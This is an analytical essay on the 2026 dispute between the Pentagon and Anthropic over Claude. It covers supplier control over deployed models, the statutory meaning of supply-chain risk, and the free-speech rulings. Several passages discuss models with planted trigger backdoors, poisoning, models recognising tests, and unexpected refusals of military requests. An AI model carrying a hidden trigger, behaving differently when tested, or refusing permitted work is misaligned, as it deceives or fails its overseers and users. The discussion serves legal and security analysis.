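Having several models can help users learn where each one fails. Kahn expects staff to become more careful when they can compare answers side by side, though she said they would also need training against automation bias. If two answers conflict, an analyst knows to go back to the source documents. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so matching answers are less reassuring than they seem.

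## What a supplier can change in a deployed model

A second supplier helps the Pentagon if the first one fails or falls behind. In March 2026 Emil Michael warned of a more alarming danger, that Anthropic could shut Claude down or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic did not have the access to do this to the copies of Claude on classified networks, and the government later stopped claiming that it did. The government argued instead that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into the next version, which is technically possible and much harder to rule out.

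### Training, filters and contract terms

An AI company can shape what its model does through training, filters that run alongside the model, and contract terms. A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. The company sets these weights in training by choosing the material and rewarding some answers over others, so that the model learns, for instance, to decline a request for a bomb recipe. Because the refusal comes from the weights, a customer can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

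Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and can record, block or redirect them. A company can change a filter without retraining the model, as long as it controls the computers the filter runs on. Contract terms don't affect the software, and they work only if the customer obeys them or the supplier finds out about a breach.

The commercial Claude has all three. Claude Gov had a much weaker filter, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The filter was a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block a prompt or alter an answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The two limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract. Anthropic could therefore affect what Claude did on a classified network only through training, which was finished before the Pentagon received the model.

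A company has far more control when it runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic released a commercial model called Fable on 9 June 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) recounts that the US government used export-control powers three days later to bar foreign nationals from it, and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. The same week, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would start telling Fable's users when it passed a flagged request to another model, Opus 4.8, after a backlash against doing so silently. Michael's fears would have been reasonable about a service like this.

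### The life of a model on a classified network

The fullest account of how Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's staff, mainly Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government did not rebut this account in California and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument.

| Stage | What the supplier can do | What the supplier cannot do |
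|---|---|---|
| Training | Choose the data, teach the model what to refuse and, in principle, plant a hidden behaviour | Make the department accept the result |
| Handover | Give the model to the department or its contractor | Keep access to the installed copy |
| Testing | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Run or supervise the tests |
| Operation | Send engineers, if the department admits them | Read prompts, change the model or switch it off |
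| Replacement | Offer a newly trained version, or decline to | Install it without the department's approval |

Once installed, the model is a fixed file, and conversations do not change its weights. If an analyst corrects a mistake on Monday, Claude can make the same mistake on Tuesday unless the surrounding software saves the correction and adds it to the next prompt.

A model can give different answers even when its file has not changed. Many systems add some randomness to a model's choice of words, and a contractor such as Palantir can change the instructions that its software sends with a user's question. Staff who noticed Claude behaving differently would therefore have had no reason to assume that Anthropic was responsible.

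Conventional software companies often fix a program by replacing a small part of it. To change Claude on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had to train a new model that replaced the old one completely. This kept Anthropic from slipping a small change into a running copy, but it also made testing more work. Training that improves one ability can affect others, so testers could not check only the part that Anthropic said it had changed.

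In a later declaration, Michael listed things Anthropic could do after delivering a model, and pointed to one remaining way to reach it, through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the department could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision. An engineer with access could still do damage, but so could any contractor's staff. OpenAI's contract for classified work also provides for engineers in military units.

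### Michael's four-page memorandum

Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The memorandum was the only analysis behind Hegseth's formal designation, which had to meet a legal definition concerned with sabotage and manipulation. In it, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause, its statements to the press and its question about the Venezuela raid, and made four claims about the technology.

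The most dramatic claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic said it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a departmental system to change or stop a running model. Axios reported the denial in April, when it appeared in the company's brief to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did not run the servers that hosted the department's model, although whoever did run them could always switch it off.

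The government changed its position on this within weeks. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The court took this as a concession that the original fear was "entirely unfounded". That seems right, since nothing in the department's record explained how Anthropic could have altered Claude or shut it off.

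Michael also warned of "drift", by which he meant that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A fixed file does not change in this way. Engineers normally use the word for a different problem, in which the world changes while the model stays the same. For example, a model trained before an enemy fielded a new missile may misidentify it in a report. This kind of drift is a good reason to retest a model regularly, but it affects every supplier's products and happens without anyone interfering.

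His third claim, that Claude could contain back doors, is harder to assess because the term has two meanings. In computer security, a back door is a secret way into a system, and Anthropic answered that charge with its evidence about access. AI researchers also use the term for a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A supplier could plant one during training without entering the customer's network. The government moved towards this second meaning when it began writing about "poisoned" versions of Claude. Michael had told the court about an audit of the department's existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

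The last claim was hidden bias, which Michael explained more fully in interviews than in the memorandum. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that on CNBC he objected to policy preferences "baked into the model" through its constitution. That document describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. On a podcast in early March, according to Semafor, he said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons using a model with such preferences, though Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets.

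This claim has a sound basis, because training does give a model preferences and Anthropic openly tries to instil them. But the constitution is public, which makes it an odd example of hidden bias. Anthropic also presented its January 2026 version as being for its general-access models, so that text does not show what the company taught Claude Gov. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do not show this either, because they came from the commercial Claude.

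### The argument about the next version

By the time the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May, the dispute had shifted from what Anthropic could do to a running model towards what it might put into a new one. Sharon Swingle, for the government, told the judges that the software might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. These claims could both be true, because the department can approve a new model without knowing everything it will do. Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

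In September, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch but did not find this decisive. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new Claude version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, adds that the majority drew on Michael's statement that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. That statement is true of versions still in training but not of a copy already on a classified network.

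The judges' point about amber is a good one, because a department that kept an old Claude for years would have fallen behind. Whoever trains the next version makes thousands of choices that the customer never sees.

However, the risk from new versions develops more slowly than the risk from a kill switch and is easier to manage. If the department distrusted a new Claude, it could keep running the old one, which would work exactly as before. Anthropic could not have used an update to cause a failure during a battle unless the department had already tested and installed it. The California court relied on this control over installation when it found that concerns about future models were not urgent. The two courts were applying different laws, but they in effect agreed that Anthropic decides what goes into a new model and the department decides when to install it.

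The majority also worried, in a passage quoted by Reuters, about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This could happen without a kill switch, and without the company intervening or wanting the operation to fail. For example, an officer might ask a model to choose between two missile batteries, and the model might decline because its training made it cautious about such questions. Refusals like this are the most realistic form of the Pentagon's fear, because public models often refuse military requests. They are also the easiest form to detect in tests.

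### Whether testing would catch an unwanted change

Before approving a new version of Claude, the cloud provider and the department tested it with prompts modelled on the work it would do. How well such tests detect unwanted behaviour depends on whether it is common, slight or deliberately hidden. The following numbers are invented.

If a new version refused half of all questions about choosing targets, testers who asked ten would almost certainly see a refusal, because the chance that it would answer all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. A broad "red line" of the kind Swingle described would therefore be hard to hide from testers who asked about the Pentagon's intended uses.

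A slight loss of quality is harder to detect. Suppose the old version gets 90% of intelligence summaries right and the new one 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, testers would need to grade about 3,800 answers from each version. They could grade fewer if they gave both versions the same questions and compared the answers in pairs. Even if they found that the new version was worse, they couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the supplier had made a mistake or sabotaged the model.

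Testing is weakest against a behaviour with a rare trigger. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 would set it off, a test of 3,000 ordinary prompts has about a 3% chance of triggering it. In service, at 10,000 prompts a day, the behaviour would appear about once every ten days. A saboteur could choose an even rarer trigger, or one that would occur only in a war.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to the Pentagon's caution. Experimenters have trained language models to change their behaviour in response to a trigger by altering surprisingly few training documents. In exercises where one team gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it, access to the training data and the model's internal workings made the goal much easier to find than questioning alone. The output of recent models during safety tests also often includes statements that someone may be testing them,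 so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

The experiments show that a supplier could plant such a behaviour in a model and that ordinary testing might miss it. They do not show that Anthropic, or any other American supplier, has done so in a model for a customer. The government could have argued in California that its tests were inadequate for this reason, but the court noted that it offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of the tests. The government also did not explain why the same tests had been good enough for earlier versions of Claude.

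The Pentagon could make the tests stricter without excluding a supplier. Anthropic suggested contractual acceptance criteria and mission-specific controls. A contract might, for example, require a new version to answer 98% of a secret set of military questions before it replaced the old one. That would catch most unexpected refusals but do little against a well-hidden trigger. To look for one, testers would also want to examine the weights and training records.

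### Whether other closed models carry the same risk

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, as OpenAI and Google do with the models that replaced Claude. Anthropic argued that Michael's concerns about opacity and drift applied to all such models. It answered the department's concern about foreign nationals on its staff by saying that other leading AI companies employ them too. The government eventually conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic.

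A buyer can reasonably consider whether it trusts a supplier. A company that has refused on principle to support certain uses may be more likely than its rivals to train a model against them. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's contract quietly and done the damage later. This argument is persuasive about secret sabotage, but less so about a company that sincerely believes it should teach its models to refuse, because such a company could cause the problem that worried the D.C. Circuit without being dishonest.

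The government's arguments about the contract are difficult to reconcile. In March it told the California court that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. In later filings it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the danger. The same must then be true of OpenAI, which signed but says that it too opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

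OpenAI says it runs and controls its own filters, so it may have more influence over a model in use than Anthropic had. How much OpenAI can change once its models are on a classified network is not public. The Pentagon has more control over Google's filters, because Google must help adjust them on request, but adjusting filters does not show the Pentagon what Google has trained into the model's weights.

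Models from other companies also refuse unexpectedly. When Li and colleagues gave conflict scenarios to public models, Claude refused less often than the OpenAI and Google models. The military versions have different safeguards, but the result suggests that a company's position on contract terms does not reliably predict how often its model will refuse.

### Downloadable weights and a second supplier

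Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, works on such models. If the Pentagon used one, it would have a copy that no company could withdraw, and it could retrain that copy to stop refusing military requests, as researchers have repeatedly done with public models. Downloadable weights would suit a commander worried mainly about refusals or losing a supplier.

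Open weights only partly solve the problem of hidden behaviour. Specialists who have the weights can study the model's internal workings, but nobody can yet read billions of numbers and list everything a model will do. A trigger planted before publication would be in the downloaded copy. Retraining might not remove it, and the department would need its own experts and computers to find out.

Even if the Pentagon downloaded a model, it would still depend on the developer for the next version. The developer might stop publishing weights or fall behind the closed models, and the department would then have full control of a model it no longer wanted. To end this dependence, the Pentagon would have to train its own leading models, which would be very expensive and might not match the companies' models.

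With a second supplier, testers who distrust a new version from one company can reject it and move the work to another company's current model, provided that model is already installed and tested. But a hidden behaviour that the testers missed would still affect any analyst who triggered it.

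## The meaning of supply-chain risk in two laws

The law may treat a model that declines a request differently from one that someone has sabotaged, though both can fail a commander. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Judge Rita Lin, in California, held on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. On 25 September two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in the other case held that the Pentagon had good grounds for finding a risk under the 2018 supply-chain act.

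### The definitions compared

Section 3252 began as part of the defence authorisation law for 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. A 2010 Senate report warned of suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code". In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

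Congress gave the 2018 act a wider reach. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes the act's purpose as keeping agencies from using information technology that poses a risk to national security. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, bars agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. Legislators would have had little need for that rule unless they expected agencies to use the act mainly against foreign companies.

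| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| When | At any stage from design to maintenance | At any stage from design to retirement |
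| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology, telecommunications and products that contain them |
| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

Both definitions concern a risk, so the government does not have to prove that anyone has tampered with a product. They differ most in who might pose the risk and what that person might do.

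In a law about military networks, "adversary" suggests an enemy. "Any person" also covers a friendly supplier, a careless engineer or a bribed employee. But the verbs determine what that person must be likely to do.

It is hard to "subvert" a system without being hostile to its owner. But "manipulate" can be sinister, as when a swindler manipulates a victim, or innocent, as when a technician manipulates a robot arm. If the 2018 act uses the word in the sinister sense, a company that openly limits its product falls outside the definition. If it uses the innocent sense, nearly any deliberate control over what a product does might qualify.

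The word "manipulate" appears again at the end of the definition, where Section 3252 uses "degrade". Degrading a system means making it worse, while someone could manipulate a system's function merely by changing it.

### What each law requires and allows

| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials; Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
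| The supplier's chance to reply | None required by the provision itself | 30 days, before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to Congress | Must discuss the less intrusive measures considered | The same |
| What the agency may exclude | The supplier's products from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | The supplier from the agency's technology purchases, including as a subcontractor |
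| Court review | A federal district court heard Anthropic's challenge | The D.C. Circuit alone, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Section 3252 covers technology that a contractor supplies for a sensitive system, but not equipment that the contractor buys incidentally while doing the job. It also gives the defence secretary no power over other agencies' purchases. The 2018 act lets each agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's work. The agency must review these decisions every year and amend them where appropriate.

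Neither law had been tested much in court. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, called the 2018 act "relatively untested", and *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column about the court on the legal blog Notice & Comment, called it rarely used. In his account of Lin's July hearing, Roger Parloff, a reporter for the national security law website Lawfare, described Hegseth's use of Section 3252 as unprecedented. The judges therefore had little to rely on beyond the laws' wording and what Congress had written about it.

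### The March designations

Hegseth ordered the designation on X on Friday 27 February, before his officials had made the case for it. Michael's risk memorandum followed on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination under Section 3252 the next day, on the recommendation of the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer.

The government offered only one earlier document in support, a preliminary report on Anthropic by an outside vendor. The report is dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Hegseth later cited.

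The designation under Section 3252 barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Hegseth's letter made the bar immediate and permanent, though it gave the company 30 days to appeal. He made the determination under the 2018 act the same day, but Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that the company did not receive it until 19 March.

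Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's demands in the contract dispute met the definition of supply-chain risk in Section 3252, a law about sabotage. He wrote that the company was seeking "an operational veto" through "unreasonably restrictive terms".

### Why Lin found no supply-chain risk

Lin held that Section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks", not positions a company takes openly in a negotiation. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow. The Pentagon might reasonably have disliked those terms, but they were not the hidden tampering that the law addresses.

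The government's lawyers argued that the terms were a warning sign. They said Anthropic had criticised the department in the press and questioned a use of Claude, so it might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing to support that "inferential leap". The company had negotiated for months and taken no action against the use it had asked about. She also noted that many technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, and the government no longer claimed that Anthropic's technology gave the company any special ability to do so.

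The only remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, and Lin thought that accepting distrust as sufficient would remove every limit from the law. A defence secretary could then label any supplier an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions. The government has separate procedures for suspending or debarring contractors, with protections for the company, but officials would have little reason to follow them if they could use Section 3252 instead.

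The government asked Lin to defer to the department because predicting security risks is its job. Lin replied that even under the greatest deference, the department must state some reason to suspect covert sabotage. She did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary. Her reading would have allowed a designation if, for example, investigators had found an Anthropic engineer planting a trigger in Claude for a foreign government.

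She also faulted the way Hegseth had reached his decision. He had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the department's documents contained no discussion of any. Six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion that the law requires. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but the department had not changed its rule.

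The government conceded these errors but called them harmless. The missing discussion of alternatives is hard to accept as harmless, because an obvious alternative was available through ordinary procurement.

The government's best reply was that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supplied. Lin noted that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum. Ordinary rules also appeared to address part of it, since they forbid most subcontracts above $45,000 with a company that the government has debarred or suspended. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, so they might not have covered every use of Claude, but the Pentagon had not explained why they would be inadequate.

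### The ban on all business with Anthropic

In a post on 27 February, Hegseth announced a ban on military contractors conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Even a valid designation under Section 3252 would not have allowed this. The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but it does not let him tell a contractor which software to use in work for unrelated customers.

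The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote in his post, because he had no authority to order it. She refused, since the post came from the secretary himself, took effect immediately and had no exceptions. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban without announcing anything, by not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it.

Contractors had reason to take the post seriously. Several law firms advised clients that they might be wise to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures returned, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The government did not rebut these figures, which cover all the measures together rather than the ban alone.

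### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems posed a risk that the 2018 act covers. The act does not contain the word "adversary", and the majority did not require evidence that Anthropic was hostile or had a bad motive.

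They relied on three facts. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude to prevent uses the company disapproves of. Those restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users requested. The third fact was the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

The reasoning fits the innocent sense of "manipulate", in which someone at Anthropic makes a design choice that keeps the product from doing something its user wants. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas raised this practical concern at the May hearing: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." If software does not carry out an officer's urgent request, the officer has the same problem whether the developer acted from malice or from principle.

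The different wording of the two laws is a good argument for the majority. Judges normally presume that legislators who choose different words mean different things. In 2018 Congress had Section 3252 as a model and kept much of its language, but replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". The judges saw no conflict with Lin's decision, which interpreted the older law's narrower terms.

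The facts support the majority less than the statutory wording does. The opinion combines restrictions trained into a model, which can make it refuse requests, with Anthropic's two contractual limits, which could not. The best-documented refusals also came from the commercial version of Claude, not the Pentagon's.

The two rulings are also harder to reconcile on alternatives than on definitions, because both laws require, in almost identical words, a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that Hegseth had merely recited this finding under Section 3252. If the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying a different model, that option existed under both laws.

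### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in the 2018 act. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary gives the opposite position, apparently because a "not" is missing.) She had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" based on the verbs beside it. Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions and extraction of data all imply deceit, so on her reading "otherwise manipulate" should cover other deceitful acts, and a company that openly enforces a term of its contract is not deceiving anyone.

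Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed. If a park bans "knives, guns and other dangerous items", a visitor may fairly assume that peanuts are allowed, though they are dangerous to some people. This method is only a guide, however, because a legislature can add a broad final term specifically to cover things unlike those it listed.

The word "maliciously" further supports Henderson's reading. Congress covered the introduction of an unwanted function only when someone does it maliciously. If "manipulate" included any deliberate change to what a product does, it would also cover introducing an unwanted function without malice, and "maliciously" would have no effect. Henderson's reading explains the list better, although the majority's better explains the change from "adversary" to "any person". Her reading can still account for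 "any person", because a dishonest employee of a friendly company may deceive the government without being its adversary.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at important points. He argued that Congress's own words pointed to different threats. A dictionary can show that "manipulate" has an innocent meaning, but not that Congress intended that meaning here. Frazier acknowledged that hearings and committee reports also cannot decide a case by themselves.

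### Three other suppliers

The consequences of each reading are easier to see in three hypothetical cases where the supplier is not in a dispute with the Pentagon.

If a foreign company sold the Pentagon routers with a secret login that let its engineers copy messages, this would clearly be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 act. The company could "extract data", so there would be no need to debate the meaning of "manipulate". Its nationality alone would not make it a risk under that act. Section 3252 would also apply if the company were working for a hostile state. If it only wanted to steal commercial secrets, the government would have to explain why it was an adversary.

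If an American drone maker programs its aircraft not to take off near airports, and says so in the manual, a unit evacuating civilians from an airfield could find that its drones will not fly. Neither Lin's reading of Section 3252 nor Henderson's reading of the 2018 act would cover the maker, because it is not an adversary and hid nothing. The majority's reading apparently would, because the maker designed its product to deny a use that its customer wanted. The maker's good reason for doing so is irrelevant if motive does not matter.

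The Pentagon could not exclude the drone maker on that basis alone. It would also have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, though the maker could probably supply a version without the block. On the majority's reading, these conditions are the main way the law distinguishes a dangerous supplier from a cautious one. They protect suppliers only if courts check that officials have really considered the alternatives.

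A cloud company's contract might openly forbid customers to use its servers for choosing military targets. If the company does not inspect what customers run, the ban does not change how the servers work. Under Lin's and Henderson's readings, the company is simply a supplier with terms the Pentagon may reject. Its status is uncertain under the majority's reading, because the judges mentioned restrictions inside the product as well as the contract dispute, and did not need to decide whether a contract term would have been enough without the training.

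The cloud company could, however, suspend the Pentagon's account if it discovered a breach. That would "deny" the use of the servers in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic could not do to a copy of Claude on a classified network. If an openly stated ban with some power to enforce it is a supply-chain risk, the cloud company is arguably a greater risk than Anthropic was.

### What the ruling means for other contractors

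The September ruling left the designation under the 2018 act in force, so contractors still cannot use Claude on defence contracts. MeriTalk had described this effect of the designation in April.

Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Although the law does not require this, a company whose engineers work on both military and civilian projects would have to keep Claude away from the military files and prove that it had done so, and switching to another model could be cheaper. The ruling may therefore have some of the effect of Hegseth's wider ban, which he lacks the power to order.

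Technology companies worry about their own products. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, joined three others in supporting Anthropic in court. After the April order, its head, Matt Schruers, complained of "substantial business uncertainty", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA objected that the September ruling widened the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

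CCIA represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in narrow exclusion powers, but its concern is well founded for AI suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons as an example of a restriction that Anthropic builds in. Other leading AI companies also train their models to refuse such requests. On the majority's reading of "manipulate", their models might also meet the first part of the definition. The companies would then have to rely on officials not to consider exclusion necessary.

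Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in its petition for a rehearing, claiming that the ruling gave the secretary and other agency heads "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). That overstates the agencies' power, because an agency must still make the required findings and defend them in court. But a supplier has few ways to win if the court defers heavily to those findings and doesn't require a bad motive.

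Suppliers may also become more reluctant to ask how the military uses their products, because the majority counted the dispute about the overseas operation against Anthropic even though the company had not objected to the use. A company that notices a possible misuse now has a reason to keep quiet, which could leave the Pentagon with less warning of real faults.

Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms or replace its model, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed a supply-chain designation to do so.

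Congress could resolve the argument about "manipulate" by amending the 2018 act. Adding "covertly" would protect the drone maker and the cloud company while still covering the foreign routers. If legislators prefer the majority's reading, they could instead name undisclosed or unwanted usage restrictions as a risk and state when an agency may act on them. The power to exclude suppliers under the act expires on 31 December 2033 unless Congress renews it. Congress has extended it once, in 2022, a year before it was due to lapse.

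## Free speech, due process and the state of the lawsuits

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Anthropic never claimed a right to its business. The constitutional dispute was about why the government excluded the company. In August, Judge Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, but in September the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that they had acted because the company refused a contract term.

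### Declining to buy and punishing speech

A company keeps its right to speak when it sells to the government. If the Army buys coffee from a roaster whose owner writes a newspaper article against a war, the Army may change suppliers because the coffee is too expensive, but usually not because of the article. If the article disrupted the Army's work, a court would weigh that disruption against the owner's right to speak.

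Anthropic's case is harder because its public statements and its contract terms were about the same thing. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) illustrated the problem with a hypothetical company that sells the national parks humane traps for relocating wolves. If the parks demand the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose, the company refuses, and officials then blacklist it, they may be punishing it for refusing a sale, even if it also explained its reasons in a newspaper.

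The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used a standard test for retaliation. Anthropic had to prove that:

1. the Constitution protected what it had said or done;
2. the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing;
3. the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government could still win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

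### Lin's finding of retaliation

The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin rejected this argument because negotiations with the government can raise matters of great public concern. In his January essay, his New York Times interview and his published refusal, Amodei had discussed how far a government should be able to use AI, a question that went well beyond the terms of one contract.

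The government did not contest the second point. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

For the third, Lin relied on the officials' own words. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In his risk memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that announcing the penalty on social media before the formal process had begun made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

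The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute had reached the press.

She also took the government's later claim that Anthropic could secretly alter a model, whatever its contract allowed, as a concession that signing would not have kept the company off the blacklist. But the government said only that a contract could not rule out tampering, which does not mean it would have blacklisted a company that signed. In March it had told her that it would not have done so.

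The government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for supporting AI regulation. The article that revealed the memo was dated 4 March, the day after the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known of it earlier.

Lin declined to give the government the extra leeway it gets when managing its own contractors. She reasoned that barring a company from every federal agency and from private deals with military contractors is an exercise of power over the public, not a decision about a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the government had been given that leeway, because the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk. At the July hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

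### The D.C. Circuit's finding of no retaliation

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, the judges attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". They had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation in an April order published by The Volokh Conspiracy.

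The sequence of events gives the majority some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, and Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting the clause, not by staying silent. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without a similar penalty. OpenAI, which had signed a contract, publicly opposed the designation and still kept the contract.

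Trump's post also fits the majority's explanation. Lin read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department as a complaint about public pressure. But in the same sentence Trump also complained about the contract, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's "Terms of Service".

Michael's memorandum supports both courts. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it allegedly sought an approval role, and only after that did he discuss the company's conduct in the press. Lin therefore overstated the role of publicity when she wrote that he had found a supply-chain risk "principally" because of it. But Anthropic had to prove only that its speech was a substantial factor, and Michael cited the company's press statements in his case against it.

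The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was blacklisted for refusing the clause or for its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. A company that refused the same clause quietly would be a better test, but there is no known example. Google withdrew from a military drone contest in February without being blacklisted, though leaving a contest is different from restricting a product the military already uses.

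The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin considered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 supply-chain act. A refused contract term is a plausible reason to stop using a supplier, but it does not explain well why a contractor would be forbidden to use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

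Both courts could therefore be partly right. The contract dispute may explain the Pentagon's own exclusion, and anger at public criticism may explain the wider bans. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied on Michael's memorandum for both, so it is hard to believe that the remarks about the press influenced only one.

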